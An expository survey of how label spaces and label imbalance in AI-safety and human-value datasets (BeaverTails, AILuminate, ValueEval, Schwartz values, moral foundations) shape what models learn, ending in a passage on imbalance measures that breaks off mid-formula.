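# Unbalanced labels in human-value datasets and what models learn from them

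## Values, labels and label distributions

A value-annotated dataset is a collection of texts in which annotators have marked the values that each text expresses. A value is a consideration, such as fairness, tradition or achievement, that people or a model's answers present as worth pursuing or protecting. Researchers use these datasets to train classifiers that detect values in text, and to test and change which values a language model favours. What a model can learn from such a dataset depends heavily on the dataset's label space, the set of labels that annotators may choose from, and its label distribution, the share of examples with each label. Many datasets made for AI safety use only harms as labels. Datasets with longer lists of values tend to have many examples of some values and almost none of others.

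### Two answers under three label spaces

Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether to skip a family festival and travel abroad. One replies, "Go home for the festival. Your family has kept it for generations, and your parents are counting on you." The other replies, "Take the trip. It's your life, and you've never seen anything like it." The replies give opposite advice, and whether a dataset records any of that difference depends on its label space.

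*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve hazard categories for a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and hate. An annotator who follows this standard decides only whether an answer is unacceptable under any of the twelve. Both chatbots' answers are plainly fine, so the annotator marks both as nonviolating. If either chatbot had included the parents' banking login, the annotator would have marked that answer as violating, because the privacy definition covers log-in credentials.

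The refined Schwartz values separate the pair easily. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) distinguish 19 values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* and define each by the goal it expresses. Going home fits Tradition (preserving cultural, family or religious traditions) and Benevolence: dependability (being a reliable member of one's group). Taking the trip fits Self-direction: action (freedom to determine one's own actions) and Stimulation (excitement, novelty and change).

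Moral Foundations Theory, a separate account from moral psychology, covers moral concerns only. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, use its revised version, which has six foundations:

- Care: not hurting others.
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes.
- Proportionality: rewards that match merit.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group.
- Authority: deference to legitimate authority, including respect for tradition.
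- Purity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

They add a label called Thin Morality for moral judgements that fit none of the other six. Going home fits Loyalty and Authority. The trip probably gets no label, since this theory doesn't treat a taste for novelty as a moral concern.

| Label space | "Go home for the festival" | "Take the trip" |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate hazards | Nonviolating | Nonviolating |
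| Refined Schwartz values | Tradition; Benevolence: dependability | Self-direction: action; Stimulation |
| Moral foundations | Loyalty; Authority | None |

These labels follow the published definitions, and real annotators would argue over some of them.

### How a text gets its labels

Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduate assistants for two months, picked the five best as their main annotators, and had at least three people label each Reddit comment independently. A comment counts as expressing Loyalty if at least half of the people who labelled it marked Loyalty. This rule tends to undercount values that are easy to overlook. If only one of three annotators notices Purity in a comment, the comment doesn't count as expressing Purity. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes a reuse of the same corpus in which one annotator's mark is enough. This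 looser rule can only add examples of each value. Label distributions therefore depend on how the annotators' votes are counted as well as on the texts.

In single-label data, every text gets exactly one label. Value data is more often multi-label, with a separate yes or no for each value. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) train classifiers on sentences from the ValueEval corpus, each labeled yes or no for each of the nineteen Schwartz values. About half of the sentences express no value. The rest express 1.13 values on average, so most of them express just one.

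A "no" label means that the annotators considered the value and did not find it. They did not consider values outside the label space, so the labels are the same whether such a value appears in every text or in none. Training on these labels therefore cannot teach a model to distinguish the two cases.

### The circle, and where to cut it

Schwartz and colleagues arrange their 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The circle has four broad regions, with Hedonism, Face and Humility on the borders between them.

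| Region | What its values emphasise | Values, in the order Yeste and Rosso use |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | New ideas, actions and experiences | Self-direction: thought; Self-direction: action; Stimulation |
| Border | | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | One's own interests | Achievement; Power: dominance; Power: resources |
| Border | | Face |
| Conservation | Order, self-restriction, avoiding change | Security: personal; Security: societal; Tradition; Conformity: rules; Conformity: interpersonal |
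| Border | | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | The good of others | Benevolence: dependability; Benevolence: caring; Universalism: concern; Universalism: nature; Universalism: tolerance |

Yeste and Rosso turn the circle into a measure of distance. Number the values from 0 to 18 in the order of the table. The distance between value *i* and value *j* is then

d(i, j) = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|),

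which is the number of steps along the shorter way round, scaled so that a full half-circle would equal 1. Tradition (10) and Security: societal (9) are one step apart, at about 0.11. Tradition and Self-direction: action (1) are nine steps apart, at 18/19 or about 0.95, the largest distance possible with 19 values. The festival answer and the trip answer are as far apart as the formula allows, and a harm taxonomy gives them the same label.

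The measure is approximate. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the real distances around the circle may not be equal. The order is also uncertain in places. Schwartz and colleagues put Benevolence: dependability next to universalism, whereas Yeste and Rosso put it next to Humility. Yeste and Rosso treat the circle as a tendency, and their method discourages a classifier from predicting opposite values together but still allows it, since people write sentences about conflicts between values.

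Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle of values to the circle of colours, which has no natural boundaries, so researchers choose where to divide the values. Schwartz's original 1992 theory had 10 values and the refined theory has 19, but researchers can also use only the four regions. They can merge fine labels into coarse ones without new annotation, but they need new annotation to split coarse labels, which don't record the finer distinctions.

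Some of these distinctions matter for prediction. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that separated two kinds of security. Concern for the safety and stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's personal safety did not predict it at all. Anyone using the single older label, Security, would have missed this difference. *Mformer* also merges distinct labels. To match two other sources, it combines Equality and Proportionality back into one label, Fairness, so a comment demanding equal pay for everyone gets the same label as one demanding higher pay for harder workers. It also counts Thin Morality as no foundation.

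Finer labels also have drawbacks. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) labels answers with 19 harm categories and reports that the categories overlapped more as they became finer. Its labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and annotators did not always agree on which labels to apply. A label set can also be fine-grained but narrow. *Opir* (2026) presents a safety taxonomy with 996 labels on three levels. It includes labels for harmless texts on sensitive subjects, such as counterspeech or general medical information, but its top-level categories mostly cover topics like toxicity, weapons and cybercrime, so labels of this sort could still fail to distinguish the festival from the trip.

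### Three families of dataset

Safety datasets label answers by category of harm. PKU-SafeRLHF is convenient to compare with the Schwartz values because both happen to have 19 labels. In one of its examples, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how, and the annotators gave it three categories: privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime. The other answer warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. It is marked safe, and its harm category is "N/A". *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes an earlier project with 14 categories, in which an answer is labeled "safe" only if it is neutral on all 14. The "safe" label therefore doesn't show which values are present in an answer.

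Other corpora start from a theory of values. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) uses several: ValueNet and ValueEval for the Schwartz values; the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, Social Chemistry and Denevil for moral foundations; and ValuePrism for rights and duties. A typical ValueNet entry is a sentence about a boy who wants to impress his parents in a baseball game, labeled Achievement, with a plus sign to show that the text supports the value. No harm category applies to this sentence, so it would be filler in a safety dataset.

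Preference datasets consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Developers use them to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In the standard formula, which Ji and colleagues use, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each answer gets a single score, which doesn't show which values led the annotators to their choice. In the bribery example, the annotators preferred the lawyerly answer, perhaps because they cared about obeying the law, wanted to keep the company out of worse trouble, or found the advice more useful. Unlike most preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF has separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same answer won on both here, so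 the rankings don't show which reason the annotators had. Kim and colleagues similarly object that preference-based training tends to pick up choices that depend on the context and miss the motives behind them.

Preference data therefore contains values, possibly many, but they are not labeled, so anyone who wants to know their distribution has to infer it from the texts.

### Missing labels and rare labels

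A model can fail to learn a value because the value has no label, or because its label has very little support, meaning few examples have it. People often confuse these two problems, which have different remedies. In an invented example, a team labels 1,000 chatbot answers for fairness, privacy and humility, but has no label for tradition. It then collects 9,000 more answers from the same source and labels them for the same three values.

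| Value | Answers that express it, of 1,000 | Labelled | Answers that express it, of 10,000 | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 300 | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Privacy | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Humility | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Tradition (no label) | 40 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The new batch raises humility from 3 labelled examples to 30. Its share is still 0.3%, and fairness still outnumbers it a hundred to one, so the distribution is as unbalanced as before. But a classifier can learn something from 30 examples and almost nothing from 3, and with enough further data the shortage would go away. Tradition still has no labelled examples. The new batch contains 360 more answers that express it, but none are labelled for it, and this would not change even if the team collected a million answers.

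To cover tradition, the dataset needs a new label, and someone must reread the existing answers to apply it. This helps only where the texts express the value. The AILuminate prompts are all meant to elicit hazardous responses, so a Tradition label would probably apply to few of the texts there, and the team would have to find different ones.

AILuminate also shows that a dataset can be balanced across its labels and still lack a label for a value. Each of its two prompt sets has 1,000 prompts for each of the twelve hazards, but there is no label for tradition. The ValueEval sentences have labels for all 19 Schwartz values, but the distribution is uneven. Humility appears in 0.24% of sentences and Security: societal in 8.6%.

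Merging or splitting categories can replace a rare label with a missing one, or the reverse. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier whose developers merged hazards when one of them had too little public training data to support a category. Weapons, for example, went into a broader category of physical harm and so had no label of its own. Trager and colleagues split Fairness into Equality and Proportionality. This gave Proportionality its own label, which was among the rarest in their corpus, along with Purity and Loyalty.

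### The claim about existing datasets

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Following the Whispers of Values* that existing datasets are "predominantly designed around AI safety principles" and "lack representations of broader values". They say this makes it hard to capture the value systems of different cultures and societies.

As a statement about all datasets, the charge is false, since ValueNet and ValueEval exist. Hu and colleagues know this. In their own survey of the field, they separate AI-centric values, such as safety and fairness, from socio-cultural ones, mention work with the Schwartz values and with Korean social values, and conclude only that AI-centric values dominate most studies. The charge is better read as a claim about proportions, but their evidence for that claim is thin. The three datasets they cite at this point, SafetyBench, R-Judge and MM-SafetyBench, are all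 safety benchmarks. Safety principles would naturally shape them, so they are weak evidence of how common such datasets are. It is also unclear whether "lack" refers to values with no label or to values with too few examples.

Hu and colleagues care about datasets because of their effect on models, where "representation" has at least three meanings. A model has a fine-grained representation of values if it can tell closely related values apart, but researchers can look for this ability in different places.

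A text classifier can confuse values that are close together on Schwartz's circle of values. One sentence in Yeste and Rosso's test data concerns fake advertisements that lure consumers with discounts and holiday offers. The annotators labeled it Security: societal and Conformity: rules, but the classifier predicted Security: personal.

A distinction between two values can show up in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. Hu and colleagues search for neurons that respond mainly to one value. If personal and societal security activate the same neurons equally, the model is not separating the two values at the level of individual neurons, though it might do so in a pattern spread over many neurons.

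A value can also show up in behaviour. Kim and colleagues tell a model to express a chosen value at a chosen strength and then measure whether its answer does so. Hu and colleagues give models a dilemma and ask how strongly they support the option that upholds a value.

A model that does well on one test of values may do badly on another. It might sort sentences about personal and societal security without a mistake and still give the same advice whichever one a user cares about. It might also give good advice even though no single neuron tracks either value. A low classification score on Humility is therefore weak evidence about how a chatbot treats humble users.

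## Why so many datasets label fairness, privacy and harm

Hu and colleagues support their claim about existing datasets with three safety benchmarks. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller count. It reviews 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all released between June 2018 and December 2024. Its definition of safety includes datasets about social, moral or ethical values, so the review gives a rough idea of how common those are.

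| Main purpose | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broad safety (several risks) | 53 | 37% |
| Social bias | 33 | 23% |
| Narrow safety (one specific risk) | 25 | 17% |
| Value alignment (ethics, norms, opinions) | 23 | 16% |
| Other, such as chat moderation | 10 | 7% |

Only about one in six of the 144 datasets in the review is mainly about values. This supports Hu and colleagues' claim better than their own three examples do, but it probably overstates the imbalance, since people who search for safety datasets will mostly find safety datasets. The review also counts datasets rather than examples, so the smallest, with 40 prompts, counts as much as the largest, WorldValuesBench, which has 21.5 million multiple-choice prompts generated from answers to the World Values Survey.

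Newer reviews cover more benchmarks but are less useful on this point. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks defined in advance. It defines AI safety as preventing or mitigating harms, so its total can't show how many datasets deal with anything else. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise sorts 40 benchmarks for tool-using AI systems by the main risk each tests.

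### Bias datasets came first

The earliest datasets in SafetyPrompts, from mid-2018, test for gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Such a program might assume that "she" means the nurse rather than the doctor. These datasets grew out of research from 2016 and 2017 on bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Of the 25 datasets released from 2018 to 2021, 14 concerned social bias, and 13 of those tested for gender bias, alone or along with other kinds of bias.

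Bias is also unusually easy to test. A researcher can write "I am a [blank] who is [blank]", fill the blanks with different groups, and compare how a model responds. HolisticBias contains 459,800 test cases built from 26 such templates and about 600 descriptive terms. Sixteen of the 33 bias datasets use templates. Templates are much harder to use for tradition or humility, because changing the value that a piece of advice expresses usually means rewriting the advice.

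This head start explains less about recent datasets. By subtraction, only 19 of the 119 datasets released from 2022 to 2024 were mainly about bias, so the share about bias fell from 56% to 16%. Most of the growth was in datasets about other risks. Anthropic and Meta released broad safety datasets in 2022. The number of datasets released each year then rose from 17 in 2022 to 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT.

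### Shared principles

While this research was under way, companies, governments and academic groups were publishing guidelines for ethical AI. A 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, cited in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), found that these guidelines largely converge on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. The guidelines differ on what these terms mean, and critics suspect that the consensus holds because the terms are vague.

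Fairness, safety and privacy became common labels for chatbot answers, but transparency and accountability mostly did not. A likely reason is that annotators can tell from an answer whether it insults an ethnic group or gives away a home address, but not whether anyone is accountable for it. The guidelines are therefore at best a partial explanation. They made some values prominent, and dataset makers kept the ones they could label. The evidence that the guidelines influenced the choice of labels is circumstantial, and the work on gender bias had separate origins.

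In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed that a language model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, call this the most popular value principle in existing work, and say that many studies turn it into a list of specific risks.

The annotation guidelines for *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large safety dataset, show how that happens. Annotators judged answers to provocative questions. The guidelines name all three principles and then add, "we do not consider Honesty!" They make exceptions for matters of law, morality and personal safety, where a false answer counts as unsafe. In one example, a model falsely says that Ukraine held a presidential election on January 6, 2021, and annotators should mark the answer safe.

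The guidelines instruct annotators to judge helpfulness only by whether the answer completes the task, ignoring law and morality. Helpfulness therefore gets a single ranking, while harmlessness is divided into fourteen named parts.

### Reports and reuse

Developers who release a model want to show that they checked it for particular dangers, and a benchmark for one danger gives them a number to publish. Of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts, 112 exist only for evaluation. Röttger and colleagues also looked at 29 releases of leading models, as of July 2024. Sixteen came with some quantitative safety results, and thirteen of those included results on at least one open dataset. These were the most popular:

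| Dataset | What it tests | Releases reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 8 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answering questions | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Responses to varied attacks | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text | 3 |

None of the five has labels for anything like the Schwartz values. All five date from 2020 or 2022, while more than two thirds of the datasets in the review appeared in 2023 or later. Developers may prefer older tests because they allow comparison with earlier models. Open datasets account for only some of the safety testing, since 11 of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

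Dataset makers also reuse each other's material. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets (23%) took some or all of their material from older ones, and in 2024, 34 of 59 did (58%). Reuse saves work, but it also carries the older dataset's subject matter into the new one.

BeaverTails, for example, takes its questions largely from Anthropic's 2022 red-team data, for which people wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers. Yao and colleagues wanted an alternative to lists of risks, but they sampled the questions for their dataset FULCRA from BeaverTails, so some of the answers they labelled with Schwartz values are about hiring a hitman. *PICACO* (2025) uses BeaverTails to align models with helpfulness and harmlessness, but other sources for Schwartz values. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (September 2026) still divides BeaverTails by type of harm. Its definitions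 are coarser than the originals, with self-harm under violence, and fraud and theft under unethical behaviour.

### Are harms easier to agree on?

For the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, annotators had no harm categories. They judged whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single step. They disagreed so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. They were split on whether a wrong answer is a harmful one, and on how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control and marijuana legalization. Ji and colleagues adopted harm labels to reduce this disagreement. They had annotators check each answer against 14 kinds of harm before ranking the answers, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

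In the full dataset, annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, 62.4% on which of two answers was more helpful, and 60.9% on which was more harmless. Annotators who guessed would agree about half the time on any of these tasks, so the difference is large. They agreed much more when they had a list of specific things to look for and a yes-or-no decision to make. Harm itself doesn't seem to make the task easier, since they agreed no more often when ranking answers by harmlessness than by helpfulness.

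It is unclear whether a list of values would work as well. Yao and colleagues report a consistency of around 0.72 for labels of ten Schwartz values and 0.65 for 58 narrower value items. They obtained these figures mainly by comparing GPT-4's answers to different prompts, and say that human annotators were about as consistent, or less so. Both figures are lower than the 81.7% for safety, but the measures and tasks differ, and none of these studies had the same annotators label the same texts with both kinds of label.

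The BeaverTails annotators were also more likely to agree than a random group would be. They were about 70 full-time workers with at least a college education, all applying the same rulebook, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they had similar cultural backgrounds. People who agree that hate speech is bad may still disagree about which sentences are hate speech. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) treats judgements of toxicity and safety as subjective, and its test data include images that people of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated for safety.

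### What BeaverTails covers

The table below matches each of the 14 BeaverTails categories to the Schwartz values it seems to protect. The matches are based on the published definitions, and some are debatable.

| BeaverTails category | Closest Schwartz values |
|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Security: personal; Security: societal |
| Terrorism, organized crime | Security: societal |
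| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Security: societal; Conformity: rules |
| Self-harm | Security: personal |
| Privacy violation | Security: personal |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | Conformity: rules |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | Security: personal; Conformity: rules |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | Benevolence: dependability |
| Child abuse | Benevolence: caring |
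| Hate speech, offensive language | Universalism: tolerance; Conformity: interpersonal |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Universalism: concern; Universalism: tolerance |
| Animal abuse | Universalism: nature |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | No close match |
| Controversial topics, politics | No close match |

On this reading, the categories relate to nine of the 19 values, all in the conservation and self-transcendence regions of the circle. The other ten values, which have no category, are both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, both kinds of power, face, tradition and humility. Eight of those ten form a continuous arc of the circle. Even the nine values with related categories are labeled only when an answer violates them, so a kind answer gets no label.

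A value can be common in a dataset's texts even if the dataset has no category for it. Yao and colleagues looked for ten Schwartz values in answers from BeaverTails and found plenty of security, conformity and benevolence, and little hedonism or stimulation, much as you would expect from the dataset's categories. But they also counted successfully completing a task as achievement, so they found a great deal of achievement even though BeaverTails has no label for it.

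The category for controversial topics can count the expression of a value as a harm. Under the guidelines, responses to questions without a definite answer should be balanced, and strong opinions are treated as unsafe. One example is eating dog meat. Annotators could give the same unsafe label to an answer that firmly defended the practice as a tradition and to one that firmly condemned it as cruel.

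The categories also differ greatly in their number of examples. *SafeSteer* (2025) and an earlier paper, *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), report that the larger release's training portion has about 301,000 examples, of which 134,185 are safe.

| Category | Training examples | Share of unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 79,544 | 48% |
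| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 24,006 | 14% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 9,233 | 6% |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | 2% |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 1% |

Violence has about 48 times as many examples as child abuse, partly because the violence category is very broad. It includes helping with crimes and giving detailed criminal instructions, even where nobody uses force. The example counts also overstate how many different answers the rare categories contain, because the dataset counts an answer once for each annotator who labels it, about 3.3 times on average. If that average holds for child abuse, its 1,664 examples come from only about 500 different answers.

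Ji and colleagues acknowledge that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented, and say they plan to add data for rare categories and perhaps new categories. PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the same group (Ji, Hong and colleagues), has more categories and three levels of severity, but every category is still a harm.

### The argument against risk criteria

Yao and colleagues think listing more harms is the wrong approach. They argue that lists of risks lack clarity, adaptability and transparency as definitions of human values. They repeat this argument in the published version of their paper, *Value FULCRA* (2024).

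They use "clarity" to mean that developers should have precise goals that reflect the whole range of human values. A list of risks describes what a model should avoid but not what it should aim for. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, explains how they relate, and breaks them down into 58 items. The argument is really about completeness, since individual harm categories are often clearer than Schwartz's values. For example, it is easier to decide whether an answer reveals someone's address than whether it expresses benevolence.

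Basic values should adapt to new dangers, whereas a list of risks needs another entry for each one. Yao and colleagues give the example of workplace manipulation, which they say existing benchmarks omit but basic values can easily describe. However, BeaverTails has a category for non-violent unethical behaviour that covers deception, betrayal of trust and "any other form of unethical conduct", so annotators could already have labelled workplace manipulation. The argument works better for differences between people. The same ten values, with different weights, can describe two cultures or two users, and a list of harms offers no obvious way to do this.

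Their best argument is transparency, meaning that people should be able to see which values lie behind a model's answer. They compare two answers to a question about what hitmen cost. One warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and offers help, and it gets positive labels for conformity, security and benevolence. The other quotes prices and gets negative labels for conformity and security, but a positive one for achievement because it does what the user asked. A harm label would show that the second answer is bad, but not that it does what the user asked. With the value labels, a developer can see a conflict between completing tasks and obeying the law, and can look for the same conflict elsewhere. However, the labels are annotators' interpretations of a text and don't show what happened inside the model.

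### The case for labelling harms first

A team with a limited budget has good reasons to start with harms, and the most important is severity. People may die if a chatbot encourages suicide or helps someone build a weapon, whereas a chatbot that recommends novelty slightly too often may lead someone to take a disappointing holiday. Severe harms deserve many labels even if they are rare. However, few benchmarks record severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 justify the distinctions on principle.

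Harm labels are also easier for a developer to act on, because everyone who trains a model on a label for child abuse wants less of it. With tradition, some users want more and others want less, so a developer who picks a side imposes it on everyone. Developers also have a legal reason to label harm. Many BeaverTails categories are crimes, and the guidelines count lower legal risk as a reason to rank an answer as safer, whereas a company won't be punished in court because its chatbot undervalues humility. Finally, harm labels are easier to check, as the jump in agreement at BeaverTails suggests.

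Some researchers build this priority into their theory. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts universal values, with an emphasis on "compliance and safety", at the top of a hierarchy. National, industry and organizational values come below and must stay within the limits set by the universal ones. On this view, datasets should cover harms first and can add other values later.

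The public seems to agree that safety is important. Jakesch and colleagues asked three groups of Americans to choose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of twelve. After removing inattentive participants, they had 516 people in a sample representative of the US population, 607 crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. When values conflicted, all three groups preferred safety to autonomy.

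Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. But when asked about specific systems, they rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did, so fairness was a higher priority for them only relative to other values. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. Of the practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference on fairness. Most of the practitioners responded to an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical.

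Datasets may emphasize fairness partly because the people who make them do, but that can't explain why tradition or stimulation is missing. Jakesch and colleagues based their survey on one by Schwartz but replaced his values with ones drawn mostly from AI ethics guidelines, so respondents couldn't choose tradition. The survey measured only how people rank the values it listed.

### Everyday advice

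The main objection to covering only harms is that most conversations don't involve any. Yu and colleagues cite estimates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that 5.9% of queries involve sexual content, 0.8% violence or extremism, 0.14% hate or toxicity, and 0.05% self-harm. That leaves about 93% outside all four categories. Some of these will involve other harms, such as fraud, but many must be ordinary requests, such as whether to go home for a family festival. A safe model can still give everyone the same advice about family, careers and free time.

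Participants in Jakesch's survey also rated the standard values of fairness, accountability and transparency as clearly less important for a system that recommends films than for one that screens loan applicants, where more is at stake. The survey didn't cover what matters more in choosing a film, but pleasure and novelty are plausible answers, and they correspond to hedonism and stimulation.

There is some evidence that people don't want AI to have a broader range of values. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) criticize research for focusing too narrowly on fairness, transparency and privacy. They surveyed 112 people in seven countries about 56 values from Schwartz's work. Yet in written comments, participants called ambition, wealth and enjoying life irrelevant to AI. They wanted AI to be neutral and under human control, and the priorities they mentioned most often were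 fairness (27 mentions) and trustworthiness (19). The sample was small, with four people per country for each of the four settings.

However, the comments are about the values an AI system should have, and good advice also depends on recognizing the values of the person asking. Someone who wants an assistant with no interest in money may still expect it to notice that they care about money when they ask whether to take a better-paid job far from their parents. Labels for wealth, achievement and family loyalty would let researchers test whether an assistant notices such values.

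## How to measure an unbalanced label distribution

Several measures describe how uneven a label distribution is, and they can give very different impressions of the same dataset. The ValueEval sentences are a good test case because Yeste and Rosso report how many sentences carry each of the 19 refined Schwartz values across the whole corpus of 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos.

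| Value | Support (% of sentences) | Sentences (approx.) | Share of all labels | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: societal | 8.64 | 6,410 | 14.8% | 1.0 |
| Achievement | 6.38 | 4,740 | 11.0% | 1.4 |
| Conformity: rules | 6.19 | 4,590 | 10.6% | 1.4 |
| Power: resources | 5.07 | 3,760 | 8.7% | 1.7 |
| Universalism: concern | 4.89 | 3,630 | 8.4% | 1.8 |
| Power: dominance | 4.53 | 3,360 | 7.8% | 1.9 |
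| Self-direction: action | 3.52 | 2,610 | 6.0% | 2.5 |
| Stimulation | 2.64 | 1,960 | 4.5% | 3.3 |
| Benevolence: caring | 2.28 | 1,690 | 3.9% | 3.8 |
| Universalism: nature | 2.15 | 1,600 | 3.7% | 4.0 |
| Security: personal | 2.07 | 1,540 | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 1.95 | 1,450 | 3.4% | 4.4 |
| Face | 1.83 | 1,360 | 3.1% | 4.7 |
| Tradition | 1.36 | 1,010 | 2.3% | 6.4 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.35 | 1,000 | 2.3% | 6.4 |
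| Self-direction: thought | 1.24 | 920 | 2.1% | 7.0 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 1.04 | 770 | 1.8% | 8.3 |
| Hedonism | 0.82 | 610 | 1.4% | 10.5 |
| Humility | 0.24 | 180 | 0.4% | 36.0 |

Only the support column comes from Yeste and Rosso. The rest is arithmetic. The supports add up to 58.19%, not 100%, because about half of the sentences express no value and a few express several. Measures of diversity need shares that add up to 1, so divide each support by the total:

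pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₉)

For Humility this is 0.24 / 58.19, or about 0.4% of all labels.

### Coverage and ratios

Coverage is the simplest measure. Choose a minimum number of examples *m*, and count how many values reach it:

coverage(m) = (values with at least m examples) / (values in the taxonomy)

The corpus covers all 19 values if the minimum, *m*, is 100 sentences per value, 18 (95%) if it is 500, and only 7 (37%) if it is 2,000. Because the result depends so heavily on *m*, the choice of *m* needs a reason, and one possible reason is precision in testing. To estimate what share of a value's sentences a classifier finds, within 10 percentage points either way, a researcher needs about 96 test sentences that express the value. If each value is as common in the test portion of this corpus as elsewhere, about 35 of the 14,569 test sentences express Humility, which gives a margin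 of about 17 points, while every other value has enough sentences to meet the 10-point margin.

Coverage is also the only measure here that can reveal a missing label, provided the taxonomy in the denominator comes from outside the dataset. AILuminate has the same number of prompts for each hazard, so it scores perfectly on every measure of balance, but its coverage of the Schwartz values is zero.

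The imbalance ratio compares each label with the most frequent one:

IRᵢ = n_max / nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of examples with label *i*. For Humility the ratio is 8.64 / 0.24 = 36. Yeste and Rosso describe the range of support as roughly two orders of magnitude, but 36 is nearer to one and a half.

The mean of the 19 ratios is 5.8, which is mild for multi-label data. Charte, Dávila and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Multilabel Imbalance with an Efficiency-Focused Approach Using Diffusion Model-Generated Synthetic Samples*, say that many multi-label datasets have means between 30 and 100, and a few exceed 1,000. The Humility label accounts for much of the 5.8 mean, which falls to 4.1 without it.

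This matters because Charte and colleagues treat a label as rare if its ratio is above the mean. Six values in the table are rare by this rule. Removing Humility lowers the mean enough that Face, Benevolence: dependability and Security: personal become rare too, although they have as many examples as before. A fixed minimum number of examples avoids this problem.

A different ratio compares the texts without a label to the texts with it. *Multi-Label Sampling based on Local Label Imbalance* (2020) distinguishes the two ratios, which differ greatly in this corpus. Sentences without Humility outnumber sentences with it by about 416 to 1. Even for Security: societal, the most frequent value, the ratio is almost 11 to 1. A classifier that decides on each value separately is affected by this second kind of imbalance for every value, including those that look frequent in the table.

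The share of labels that go to the most common values is easier to picture. The five most common values account for 53.6% of all labels, and the five rarest account for 8.1%. If all 19 values were equally common, any five would account for 26.3%.

### Entropy and the effective number of values

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess which value a randomly chosen label names:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, H, is zero if all labels are for the same value, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, if all K values are equally common. Dividing H by ln K gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. *Diversity in Biology* (2019) calls this Shannon's equitability. Here H is 2.695 and ln 19 is 2.944, so normalised entropy is 0.92.

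It is hard to tell how much imbalance a score of 0.92 out of 1 represents. Ecologists had the same trouble with species and prefer to convert entropy into an effective number. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes this as the number of types in an imaginary, perfectly balanced collection that is as diverse as the real one. The conversion is exp(H), which gives 14.8. By this measure, the corpus is as diverse as one with 14.8 equally common values.

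There is a whole family of such numbers, which ecologists call Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula:

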